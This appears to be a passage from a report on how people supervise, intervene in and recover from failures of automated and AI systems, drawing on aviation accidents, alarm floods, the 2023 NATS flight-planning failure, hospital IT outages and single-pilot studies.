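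The instruments on Flight 214 displayed the falling speed, but the pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing, which made them less likely to look. Believing that a machine is handling a task can therefore delay people from noticing a problem even when the evidence is visible. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news summary of Endsley's design guidelines, includes the recommendation that systems make it very obvious when they hand a task back to the human. That would address much of the problem on Flight 214, provided the crew were not too busy to see the signal.

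A similar misunderstanding preceded an earlier crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. Gouraud and colleagues recount that the pilots entered a descent value in the wrong units and came down far more steeply than they intended. Only the selection button, not the display, showed which unit was in use.

In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic at night after the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable. The crew knew at once that they had to take over, but this meant flying by hand at high altitude with some of the information they needed in doubt. They did not recover from the stall that followed, and everyone on board died. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the crash among accidents that suggest operators may be unable to examine the situation, find a solution and retake control when automation fails.

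The pilots of Flight 447 noticed the problem almost immediately but did not understand it in time. The same fault disabled the autopilot and deprived them of reliable speed data, so they had to take over just when the task had become unusually hard. An AI controller on a column could fail in the same way. If it switches itself off because its sensors disagree, the operator has to run the column while working out which readings to trust.

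In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the weak point was the designers' assumption that pilots would promptly recognise and counteract the automatic system if it pushed the nose down in error. But the faulty sensor that triggered the system also set off other warnings, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems mattered while the system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

A design can look safe on paper because its time budget assumes a quick human response. The response time should be measured with people who don't know which fault is coming and who are dealing with every alert it would produce. Test pilots who expect a fault will respond faster than an ordinary crew that doesn't.

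All of these aircraft used conventional automation. Their evidence applies to learned AI mostly where it concerns the time people need to intervene. People monitor a machine less closely when they trust it, and they need time to regain an understanding of the situation, whether or not the machine learned its behaviour from data.

Operators may well need more time to understand a failure when the system uses learned AI. Ong and colleagues point out that engineers gave earlier aviation automation explicit failure modes and standard alerts. For example, pilots must not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds its limit. A language model that advises doctors may have no such limit. Investigators of the Asiana crash could determine what the autothrottle's mode meant, but an operator puzzled by a learned controller may have no named mode to look up, during the event or afterwards.

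### Alarm floods

Plants use alarms to help operators notice faults sooner. But a single failure can set off many alarms. When a cooling pump stops, the flow falls, temperatures and pressures rise, and neighbouring equipment begins to malfunction. Each of these changes sets off its own alarm. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them.

A flood of alarms can quickly use up the time budget. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to read an alarm and judge whether it matters, so she can handle 4 a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 6 a minute and reaches 30 after 5 minutes. If she works through them in order, she will reach the next alarm 7.5 minutes after it arrives. If that alarm is for the column with 10 minutes to its limit, she will have 2.5 minutes left when she starts reading it.

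Few operators handle alarms strictly in order. They skip alarms that look familiar and silence the sound so that they can think. This is sensible, but it can make them miss an important alarm that resembles many unimportant ones.

In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. Operators had been struggling with a plant upset for hours before the fire, and the US Chemical Safety Board identified an alarm flood as one of the problems. In such conditions, a safety plan that requires a prompt response to one more alarm relies on someone who is already overloaded.

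The usual remedy starts with the purpose of each alarm, which should be to alert the operator to a condition that requires action, early enough for her to act. Messages that require no action belong in a log. Engineers can then rank the remaining alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon they will occur, and suppress those that only report the effects of a known failure. When a pump stops, for instance, the operator doesn't need a separate alarm for low flow from that pump.

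AI could help operators handle alarm floods by grouping alarms that have a common cause. It could also make the floods worse by adding its own warnings about unusual patterns, most of which turn out to be harmless. If it groups alarms wrongly, it may put the important one in a group the operator has already dismissed. An AI tool that sorts alarms needs the same scrutiny as one that moves valves, because a mistake by either can use up the time the operator has to intervene.

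Alarm floods matter to the safety calculation because engineers often count the operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. In the earlier example, which gave one accident in 10,000 years, we assumed that the operator fails to respond one time in ten. That assumption is reasonable only if the operator usually has time to act.

With the 1-minute margin in the pump example and the same spread of response times, she would fail 31% of the time, and the accident would happen about once in 3,200 years. If the fault were hidden for 4 minutes, it would happen about once in 1,100 years. Nearly all the protection would then come from an independent shutdown system rather than from her.

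A plant that installs an AI controller should recalculate the credit it gives to the operator, even if the alarms and staff stay the same. The old calculation may assume that the operator sees an upset develop from its first minute.

### Choosing how to intervene

An operator who suspects the AI is wrong can correct a single output, limit what the AI can do, reduce the automation in steps, disengage the AI entirely or shut the process down. Each option requires different authority and controls, and each can do harm if the AI was right.

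| Intervention | Example | Authority and controls needed | Risk if the intervention is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one output | A radiologist overrules a mark on one scan | Authority over the case; a way to record a different answer | A wrong answer replaces a right one, for one patient |
| Limiting the AI | An operator caps how far the AI may open the steam valve | Permission to change limits; a display showing that the limit is active | The limit blocks a large correction that the process needs |
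| Reducing automation by steps | A pilot drops from a programmed route to a chosen heading and altitude | Free choice of mode; a clear display of what remains automatic | More work for the crew, and confusion over who is controlling what |
| Disengaging the AI | An operator switches off the controller and sets the valves | Authority to take over without approval; manual controls, reliable readings and the skill to use them | A less well-prepared person replaces a controller that was working |
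| Shutting down | An operator stops the feed and the heat | Standing authority to halt production; a stop control that leads to a safe state | Lost production, and the hazards of stopping and restarting |

Gaube and colleagues say the feasibility of an intervention depends partly on its cost and risk. Cost also affects how willing operators are to act, since people hesitate to press a button if pressing it wrongly will lose the company a day's output.

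In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) observes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it means a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial way around the problem. He wants designers to provide interventions that change the AI's behaviour for one case or a limited period while the system stays ready to resume.

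Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they need. Pausing an automatic parking system while children walk past takes little thought. Taking over the steering takes somewhat more. Changing the system's data, thresholds or rules is harder still, because the person has to predict the effect. The next three levels are experimenting with a change to see what happens, making changes that take effect later, and intervening in several connected processes at once. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on users. The ranking is still a useful warning about emergencies, because an operator with 3 minutes left can press a pause button but probably can't work out a new threshold.

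Herrmann uses a truck's brake assistant to show the danger of switching an automated function off completely. The assistant is meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but it may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

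Automatic resumption suits the truck because the assistant is a safeguard and leaving it off is dangerous. But if the AI controller on a column with a faulty temperature sensor resumed after ten minutes, it would read the same false temperature and open the steam valve again. When the AI may be the source of the danger, it should stay off until a person decides that it is fit to resume.

Pilots have a rule for choosing between the less drastic options, which Ong and colleagues call one of aviation's "golden rules". It says that pilots should understand what the automation is doing at all times. If they lose that understanding, they should reduce the automation step by step, or disengage it, and control the aircraft manually until they regain it. The rule is useful because it lets pilots act when they are confused, without first having to prove the automation wrong.

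Reducing automation in steps, rather than disengaging it all at once, lets the pilot take on the work gradually. The crew of Flight 447 did not have that choice. But each step takes time and leaves the machine doing part of the task, so the pilot must know which part. When only seconds remain, disengaging completely may be safer if the pilot can fly the aircraft well by hand, though routine automation may have weakened that skill.

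A plant could build similar steps into an AI controller. An uneasy operator could move it back to Yokkaichi's original arrangement, in which the AI proposes valve settings and the operator approves them. If she remained uneasy, she could return the column to conventional control, and to manual control only if that failed too. The approval stage would be useless in a fast upset, because she would have to judge every proposal while the pressure rose.

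Some interventions do little enough harm that an operator can make them before she understands the problem. When the AI controller masked the failing pump, the operator had 6 minutes but needed 9, including 3 to work out what was happening. If she reduces the steam as soon as she notices the pressure climbing, she needs exactly the 6 minutes she has. If the plant has already set a rule to reduce the steam when pressure rises with the cooling valve wide open, she also saves most of the minute she would have spent deciding. She can then look for the cause while the column cools.

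How sure an operator should be before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that reducing the steam for an hour costs $5,000 in lost production, a full shutdown costs $500,000, and either would prevent an accident costing $10 million. An action is worth taking when the chance of the accident exceeds the cost of the action divided by the cost of the accident, which is 0.05% (1 in 2,000) for reducing the steam and 5% (1 in 20) for the shutdown. Counting possible injuries would lower both thresholds. An operator who has only a shutdown button must be a hundred times as sure as one who can also reduce the steam, and will usually spend time becoming that sure.

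The gentler intervention is the better choice in this calculation only if it works. Reducing the steam does not fix a ruptured pipe, and an operator who tries several mild measures first may find out too late that she needs to shut down. A plant can guard against this by setting a deadline for starting the shutdown. If the shutdown takes 1 minute to carry out and the process needs 3 minutes to respond, she must start it with at least 4 minutes left, even if she is still trying other measures.

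Herrmann argues that if people keep making the same correction, someone should change the AI system permanently, and that organisations need to record interventions to see the pattern. For example, if every operator caps the steam valve on cold nights, the controller probably handles cold nights badly, and until engineers fix it, the plant relies on whoever is on shift to remember the cap.

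## Restoring safe operation after the AI system fails

Recovery starts with stopping the faulty AI system. The operation then has to continue without it, and someone has to find out whether it had already done harm. Recovery has six steps, often led by different people.

| Step | Who leads it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the failure | Operator, pilot or clinician on duty | Readings or records that don't come from the AI; someone to tell at any hour |
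| Reach a safe state | The same person, or an automatic system | Authority, working controls and a safe state chosen beforehand |
| Run at reduced capacity | Shift supervisor or head of department | Trained staff, equipment that works without the AI, a list of priorities |
| Check what the AI did before anyone caught it | Senior specialists and engineers | Logs of the AI's outputs and of what people did with them |
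| Clear the backlog | Operations or department manager | More capacity than new work requires |
| Decide whether the AI may return | A named manager, advised by engineers and users | The cause of the fault, test results and freedom to refuse |

The steps can overlap. A hospital may start reviewing old scans while its staff are still reading new ones without the AI system, although both jobs need the same radiologists.

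### Safe states in the three industries

The operator of the distillation column could keep it in a safe state while others looked for the fault. If that had not worked, she could have shut the column down, though stopping and restarting have their own hazards.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if an AI assistant fails, the crew first need stable flight, by hand or on the conventional autopilot, and then a runway they can reach with the fuel on board. Air traffic controllers cannot halt the aircraft already in their airspace either, but they can keep others on the ground to reduce traffic to what they can handle without the failed system.

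Stopping treatment when an AI system fails may be the most dangerous choice for a patient. If a computer that adjusts anaesthetic doses fails during surgery, the anaesthetist has to go on giving the drugs by hand. An insulin pump's preset rate is safe for a while but doesn't respond when blood sugar rises or falls. The time a scan can wait to be read also varies, from a few days for a screening mammogram to much less for a head scan of someone who may be bleeding. A hospital with several AI systems therefore has to choose a safe state for each and work out how long that state will remain safe.

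### The British air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans failed at NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control. A flight plan gives an aircraft's type, speed and route, and controllers need that information before the aircraft reaches them. A panel reconstructed the day in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software followed rules that engineers had written, so this was not an AI failure, but the review is one of the best records of people doing an automatic system's work by hand at short notice.

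A single flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, caused the failure. The route included a navigation point in North Dakota coded DVL, the same code as Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. Its designers had programmed it to stop in such cases so that it would not pass corrupt data to controllers. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. Each time engineers reconnected the system, that plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped it again.

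| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop; staff begin entering flight plans by hand |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries a restart |
| 09:06 | NATS contacts a specialist on call at home |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives on site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | Engineers hold a call with the software's manufacturer |
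| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 13:26 | The system processes test flight plans successfully |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

When the system failed, NATS held flight data for the next four hours, but that data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height and route. Staff had seven terminals for entering data and could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour with the automatic system. They therefore concentrated on updating flights already in the air, and NATS cut departures to match. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but the manual fallback kept people safe only because NATS stopped most of the traffic.

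NATS estimated that a manual fallback with 80% of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. It also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff had prevented all of that loss, the expense would have been justified only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that a full manual fallback was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

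The diagnosis took longer than it needed to. The specialist could not do a full restart from home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Engineers followed the usual order for seeking help, so they did not reach the manufacturer until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after the call. If NATS had called at 09:06 and recovery had taken the same time, the system would have been restored at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. Recovery might have taken longer, because by 12:39 the engineers on site had done work that helped the manufacturer rule out several causes. Organisations that rely on an outside supplier's AI may still need to let staff on duty call the supplier before they have tried everything else.

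The disruption affected about 700,000 passengers, and Aviation News reported that 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled. NATS closed its communications centre for airlines and airports at 15:00, before it eased any restrictions. Airlines complained that they still had aircraft and crews in the wrong places. Disruption at Bristol Airport lasted until 4 September, a week after engineers fixed the software.

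### Hospital outages in 2024

Hospitals have had longer outages, also from causes other than AI. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's systems so that attackers can demand payment. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) records that the company did not fully restore its services until December 2024.

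Laboratories were working at about 45% of normal capacity in the third week and 54% in the fourth, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Emergency departments stayed open. Family doctors could request most kinds of blood test only in urgent cases, and other providers took over some of the testing. In the last week of June, the two worst-affected hospital groups diverted 29 donor organs to other hospitals. By late July, laboratory capacity had reached only 67% of normal, and NHS England reported that some staff were still moving from paper back to computers.

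Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 laboratory systems. It checked them before reconnecting them to hospitals and returned testing to family doctors one borough at a time. It first restored the systems that mattered most to patients and left the personnel and purchasing systems until last. By 22 September, NHS England had counted 10,152 postponed outpatient appointments and 1,710 postponed procedures at the two hospital groups.

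The delays harmed patients. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported long-term or permanent harm to at least two people, moderate harm to at least 11 and low harm to more than 120. In BBC News's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, a hospital spokesperson said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's unexpected death. Working on paper kept urgent care going but could not make up for the loss of half the laboratory capacity.

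A faulty update is usually easier to reverse than an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the services they timed, 58% recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days.

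Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the same outage at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. They counted 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, and staff repaired 729 by hand. Most devices were working again within 24 hours. The patient record system kept running, and nurses could use phones to give medication where the nearest computer was down. Staff who link the IT department with the wards rang every unit, then put sticky notes on broken computers that someone had already reported. Dennis and colleagues are assessing their own organisation's response. They think it went well, but they admit one serious delay. The first reports came at 1:30 a.m., and nobody told the IT executive on call until 3:40.

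Recovery time can depend on what caused the AI system to fail. After a bad model update, engineers may be able to reinstall the previous version within hours. But if an attacker has tampered with the model or its training data, engineers may not know which version to trust, and staff could be working without the AI system for months.

### Working out the backlog

Suppose a hospital department receives 600 scans a day. With AI it keeps up, but without AI its staff can read only 400. During a three-day outage they read 1,200 of the 1,800 scans that arrive, which leaves 600 waiting. Once the AI is back, the department can read 700 a day. New scans take up 600 of those readings, so only 100 a day go towards the backlog, and clearing it takes six more days. In general,

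days to clear = (daily arrivals − reduced capacity) × days of outage ÷ (restored capacity − daily arrivals).

Clearing the backlog would take (600 − 400) × 3 ÷ (700 − 600) = 6 days. Each further day of outage would add two days.

The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on spare capacity. If the department could read only 620 scans a day after the outage, the backlog would take 30 days to clear, and at 600 it would never clear. A hospital that has used AI to keep its number of radiologists as low as possible may be close to that position. It can pay for overtime, send scans elsewhere or postpone routine appointments. In the original example, overtime that added 100 readings a day would clear the backlog in three days instead of six.

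The order in which staff read scans matters as much as the number waiting. Suppose 150 of each day's 600 scans are urgent. If staff read those first, they still have time for 250 routine scans a day, and the backlog contains only routine scans. If they read strictly in order of arrival, an urgent scan that arrives at the end of the third day has 600 scans ahead of it, which is a day and a half of work.

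The calculation also assumes that staff can still read 400 scans a day accurately without the AI. The department needs to have measured this before the outage.

### Finding the errors of a silent failure

In an announced outage, everyone knows when the AI stopped, and the work it didn't do is waiting in a queue. A silent failure leaves no such queue because the AI keeps producing outputs, but some of the finished work is wrong and nobody knows which parts.

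Fortune (2025) reported that a healthy man in his twenties in Britain was invited to a diabetes screening appointment. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis, and they checked his records. The diagnosis had come from a summary written by an AI tool called Annie. The error had already spread from the summary to his medical record and the screening service, so correcting the summary alone would not have been enough. Someone reviewing a silent failure has to trace what people and other computers did with each wrong output.

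It was partly luck that he had a blood test booked for the next day. Nobody has a good count of how often such errors reach patients. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has begun collecting cases to fill that gap. In its survey of 124 safety, quality and compliance leaders, nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. That figure counts only leaders who noticed an error, and silent errors are the hardest to notice.

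A review should go back to the last time someone confirmed that the AI was working properly, which may be long before the first known error. Suppose a hospital department discovers a fault that could have begun 30 days ago, and the AI has handled 18,000 scans since then. Even with a repaired AI helping on new scans, the department can reread only 100 of these scans a day, so rereading them all would take 180 days.

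Engineers can shorten the review by finding out which scans the fault could have affected. If the fault involved only one scanner, which produced a tenth of the images, reviewers have 1,800 scans to reread and need 18 days. They should start with the patients whom further delay would harm most, and read the scans without seeing the AI's original answer.

Reviewers can check a random sample of the other scans to test whether the engineers identified all the affected ones. If they check n scans and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate among the other scans is below 3/n. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%. But 1% of the remaining 16,200 scans is 162, so the hospital should check many more if an error could kill a patient.

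Gaube and colleagues call this work systemic oversight, and a radiologist who corrects single scans may not have the logs or the time to do it. Logs kept only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would cover a fault that began 30 days ago, but not one that had gone unnoticed for a year. A chemical plant needs similar records to identify which batches it made while the controller was wrong.

### Deciding whether the AI may return

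A system may still be unsafe to use after it restarts. After the test flight plans succeeded, NATS waited an hour before it resumed automatic processing and almost another hour before it began to ease restrictions. It also installed a filter to stop the same combination of conditions from disabling the system again.

Before an AI system returns to service, engineers should know what went wrong, or at least have removed the part that failed. The repaired version should then correctly handle the cases that exposed the fault, along with a set of ordinary and difficult cases with known answers. Someone should repeat these tests after every later update. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of its flight-planning software could have passed the troublesome plan to staff and kept working. The manufacturer had left out the check that made this possible when it rewrote the software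 in 2021, and NATS had never known the check existed. A supplier that retrains an AI model could lose a safeguard in the same way, especially if nobody recorded what the old model did well.

Tests on stored cases may miss problems with current equipment or patients. The AI can therefore run for a while in shadow mode, producing answers that staff do not see while they do the work themselves. Someone then compares the AI's answers with the staff's. If the original fault does not recur in 3,000 cases, the department can be about 95% confident that it now affects fewer than 1 case in 1,000.

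A shadow trial adds to the backlog when staff are already behind. At 400 scans a day, 3,000 cases take seven and a half days, during which the backlog grows by 1,500 scans that would take another 15 days to clear. The department would probably do better to run most of the tests on stored scans with confirmed diagnoses and keep the shadow trial short. A plant can run a shadow trial more easily, because a conventional controller can run the column while the AI only proposes valve settings. Engineers can then return control of the valves to the AI within narrow limits and widen them as it proves reliable.

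The person who decides whether to turn the AI back on should be able to say no. A production manager who loses money every hour that the AI is off should not make that decision alone. Operators and clinicians also need to know what the repair changed, because the repaired system may fail in new ways.

Sometimes the right decision is to withdraw the AI from part of its work. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reported that Google had removed its AI-written summaries from two searches about normal liver blood test results, after the Guardian found misleading information in some of Google's health summaries. A hospital could likewise switch off a scan-reading tool for one type of scanner and keep it for the rest. Withdrawal protects only future users, so someone still has to find the people who have already relied on a wrong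 answer.

Hospitals sometimes withdraw AI tools for reasons other than safety. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, an executive at FMOL Health in Louisiana said the health system had cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than promised. The number of AI tools that hospitals retire is therefore a poor measure of how many were dangerous.

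### What a usable fallback plan contains

Staff need data and equipment that remain available after the failure. In October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center shut down its network after a cyberattack. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from a group of medical physicists, reports that staff lost access to phones, email, stored scans and patients' contact details. When radiotherapy patients arrived for cancelled treatments, staff had to ask them for their contact information. The treatment-planning computer still worked because it used a different operating system, and staff could send it new scans directly. A printed list of the week's patients, with their phone numbers and treatments, would have solved part of the problem cheaply. The equivalent for the distillation column is a sheet at the control desk listing normal valve positions for each feed rate.

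A plan also needs the supplier's emergency number and the names and phone numbers of people who can do the work without the AI system, including at night and on public holidays. It should set out which work comes first, which can wait, and which other organisations have agreed to help. Clinicians and operators should settle these priorities beforehand, because disagreements are harder to resolve in the middle of the night.

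It also has to state when to stop. The hospital department might send emergency patients elsewhere once an urgent scan has waited an hour, or once too few radiologists are available to read 150 scans a day. The column's operator might shut it down if she cannot tell within ten minutes which of two instruments is right. Without a limit set in advance, tired staff may keep going because each extra hour seems manageable.

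Sending patients elsewhere moves some of the risk to the hospitals that receive them. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a study of hospitals near one under cyberattack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. This is only one study of one attack, but it gives neighbouring hospitals good reason to agree in advance how many extra patients they can take.

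Finally, the plan should list the tests that the AI must pass before it returns to service and name the person who can refuse to restore it. The test cases and their confirmed answers should be stored on a separate system, so that an attack or outage that disables the AI does not make them unavailable too.

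## Staffing, workload and responsibility

A fallback plan needs enough people to carry it out, and AI gives employers a reason to keep fewer. An employer can remove one of two people from a post, give one person several systems to supervise, or move the supervisor to another site. The remaining staff may cope on an ordinary day but be too few when something fails.

### How many systems one person can supervise

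Researchers who study how people work with robots use a figure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to attend to it. The estimate is

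fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort = neglect time ÷ interaction effort + 1.

Suppose an operator in a central control room supervises AI controllers on several distillation columns. Each controller can run for 9 minutes without attention, and she then spends 1 minute on it. The fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. After attending to the first controller, she can attend to the other nine and return to the first just as its 9 minutes end.

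That schedule leaves her no spare time and works only if no two columns need her at the same time. In a standard queueing calculation, where both times vary randomly around the same averages, the average wait for her attention is about 2 minutes. With five columns, it is about half a minute.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort also rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. If the operator needs an extra half-minute per visit to recall what a column was doing, her fan-out falls from 10 to 7. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a newer model in *Fan-Out Revisited* and report that it is more accurate than the usual ones. An employer can also measure the limit directly by adding systems in a simulator until overall performance stops improving.

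But a test of ordinary performance won't reveal what happens if a faulty software update stops all ten controllers together. At 1 minute each, the last column waits 9 minutes. If a column can safely wait only 4 minutes, the operator can look after five at most, because she reaches the fifth after 4 minutes. The limit for a shared fault is therefore

safe waiting time ÷ time to deal with each failure + 1, rounded down.

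Failures usually take longer to deal with than routine requests. If each failure takes 3 minutes, one supervisor can safely oversee two columns. If ten needed help at once, the last would wait 27 minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. The robot loses only time by waiting, so the ordinary fan-out estimate is a reasonable guide. Where waiting could cause harm, as with a boiling column or a patient, the employer should calculate both limits and use the lower one. Shared faults are a particular concern when every system runs the same AI model, because all the copies have the same weaknesses and may receive the same bad update.

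### One pilot at the controls

Aviation has studied reduced staffing more thoroughly than most industries. Large airliners need at least two pilots, and long flights carry extra ones so the crew can take turns sleeping. Extended minimum-crew operations would use only two pilots. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow.

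The manufacturers argue that today's cockpit automation, with some additions, can support a lone pilot during cruise. Airbus says crews could organise their time in the cockpit better. European rules already allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal would extend an existing practice. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* also lists supporters' other arguments, including lower costs, a shortage of pilots and the long decline in crew numbers. In the 1950s, a cockpit might also have held a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator.

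EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether the proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the two arrangements in scenarios ranging from a drift off altitude to a fire or a hijacking. It drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

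*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at three in the morning, and one pilot in each slept in the cockpit while the captain flew. For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest early, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. Those crews completed the emergency steps as quickly as the two crews that had finished their rest. But in one of the three, the woken pilot did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did the work alone.

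The experiment had so few crews that it could have missed a large effect. The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to recruit them. The final report says that 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, which means four crews out of five.

In the second experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the other pilot alone in the cockpit but didn't sleep, so the experiment tested the effect of the captain's absence without the grogginess of waking. During each flight, a passenger's illness worsened, improved and then became a heart attack. Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. One pilot chose an airport that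 had already closed and discovered the mistake only while explaining his plan to the returning captain.

In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed because a second warning sounded. The pilots said that the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft. This partly supports the argument, reported by AviTrader, that the most advanced airliners could suit solo flying in cruise.

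The final report identifies hazards that go beyond those two scenarios:

| Event | Both pilots awake in the cockpit | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The flying pilot falls ill | In one simulation, a colleague noticed subtle signs after 90 seconds on average | No single instrument detects every form of illness or impairment |
| The flying pilot makes a mistake | The other pilot can catch it | The flying pilot must check their own work |
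| An emergency needs both pilots | Both can act at once | The woken pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes |
| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Each has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on a mask | The sleeping pilot must also wake up and understand the danger in that time |
| The flying pilot needs the toilet | The other pilot takes over | The flying pilot may have to wait through a 150-minute rest period |

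Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but if a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the crew would arrive 7.5 minutes later on average. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not find that operating with a lone pilot is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support that pilot, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. Still, anyone who wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement is as good.

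Pilots' organisations oppose the change. The European Cockpit Association argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm flight safety. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, called the study a validation of pilots' concerns. Both organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake, but the hazards in the table don't depend on their claims. The savings are also uncertain, because Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

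In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study ended that June, EASA turned to developing a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The agency can test this equipment with two pilots still on board.

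The US Federal Aviation Administration announced in September 2026 that it would stop letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* gives the reasons, which include falsified training records and an accident rate about twice that of other Citations flown by one pilot. The comparison covers only aircraft flown by one pilot, so it does not show how much safer a second pilot would have made them.

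### Supervising from a distance

Hospitals have long used remote supervision in intensive care. In a tele-intensive care unit, specialist doctors and nurses use monitors, records and video to follow patients in several hospitals, and advise bedside staff.

*Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications, and Length of Stay* (Thomas et al., 2009) compared about 4,100 patients in six American intensive care units before and after remote monitoring began. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 12.0% to 9.9%. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was 0.85 times the earlier risk (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.03), so the fall could have been due to chance. Only the sicker patients seemed to benefit.

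Local doctors gave the remote team full authority to treat patients in only 31% of cases. For the rest, the team could intervene only when a patient's life was in danger. These limits may have weakened the benefit, though the study was not designed to test whether they did.

A randomised trial in 30 Brazilian intensive care units also had discouraging results. In *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira et al., 2024), remote specialists led daily rounds by video. Patients stayed an average of 8.1 days in units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and deaths did not fall significantly.

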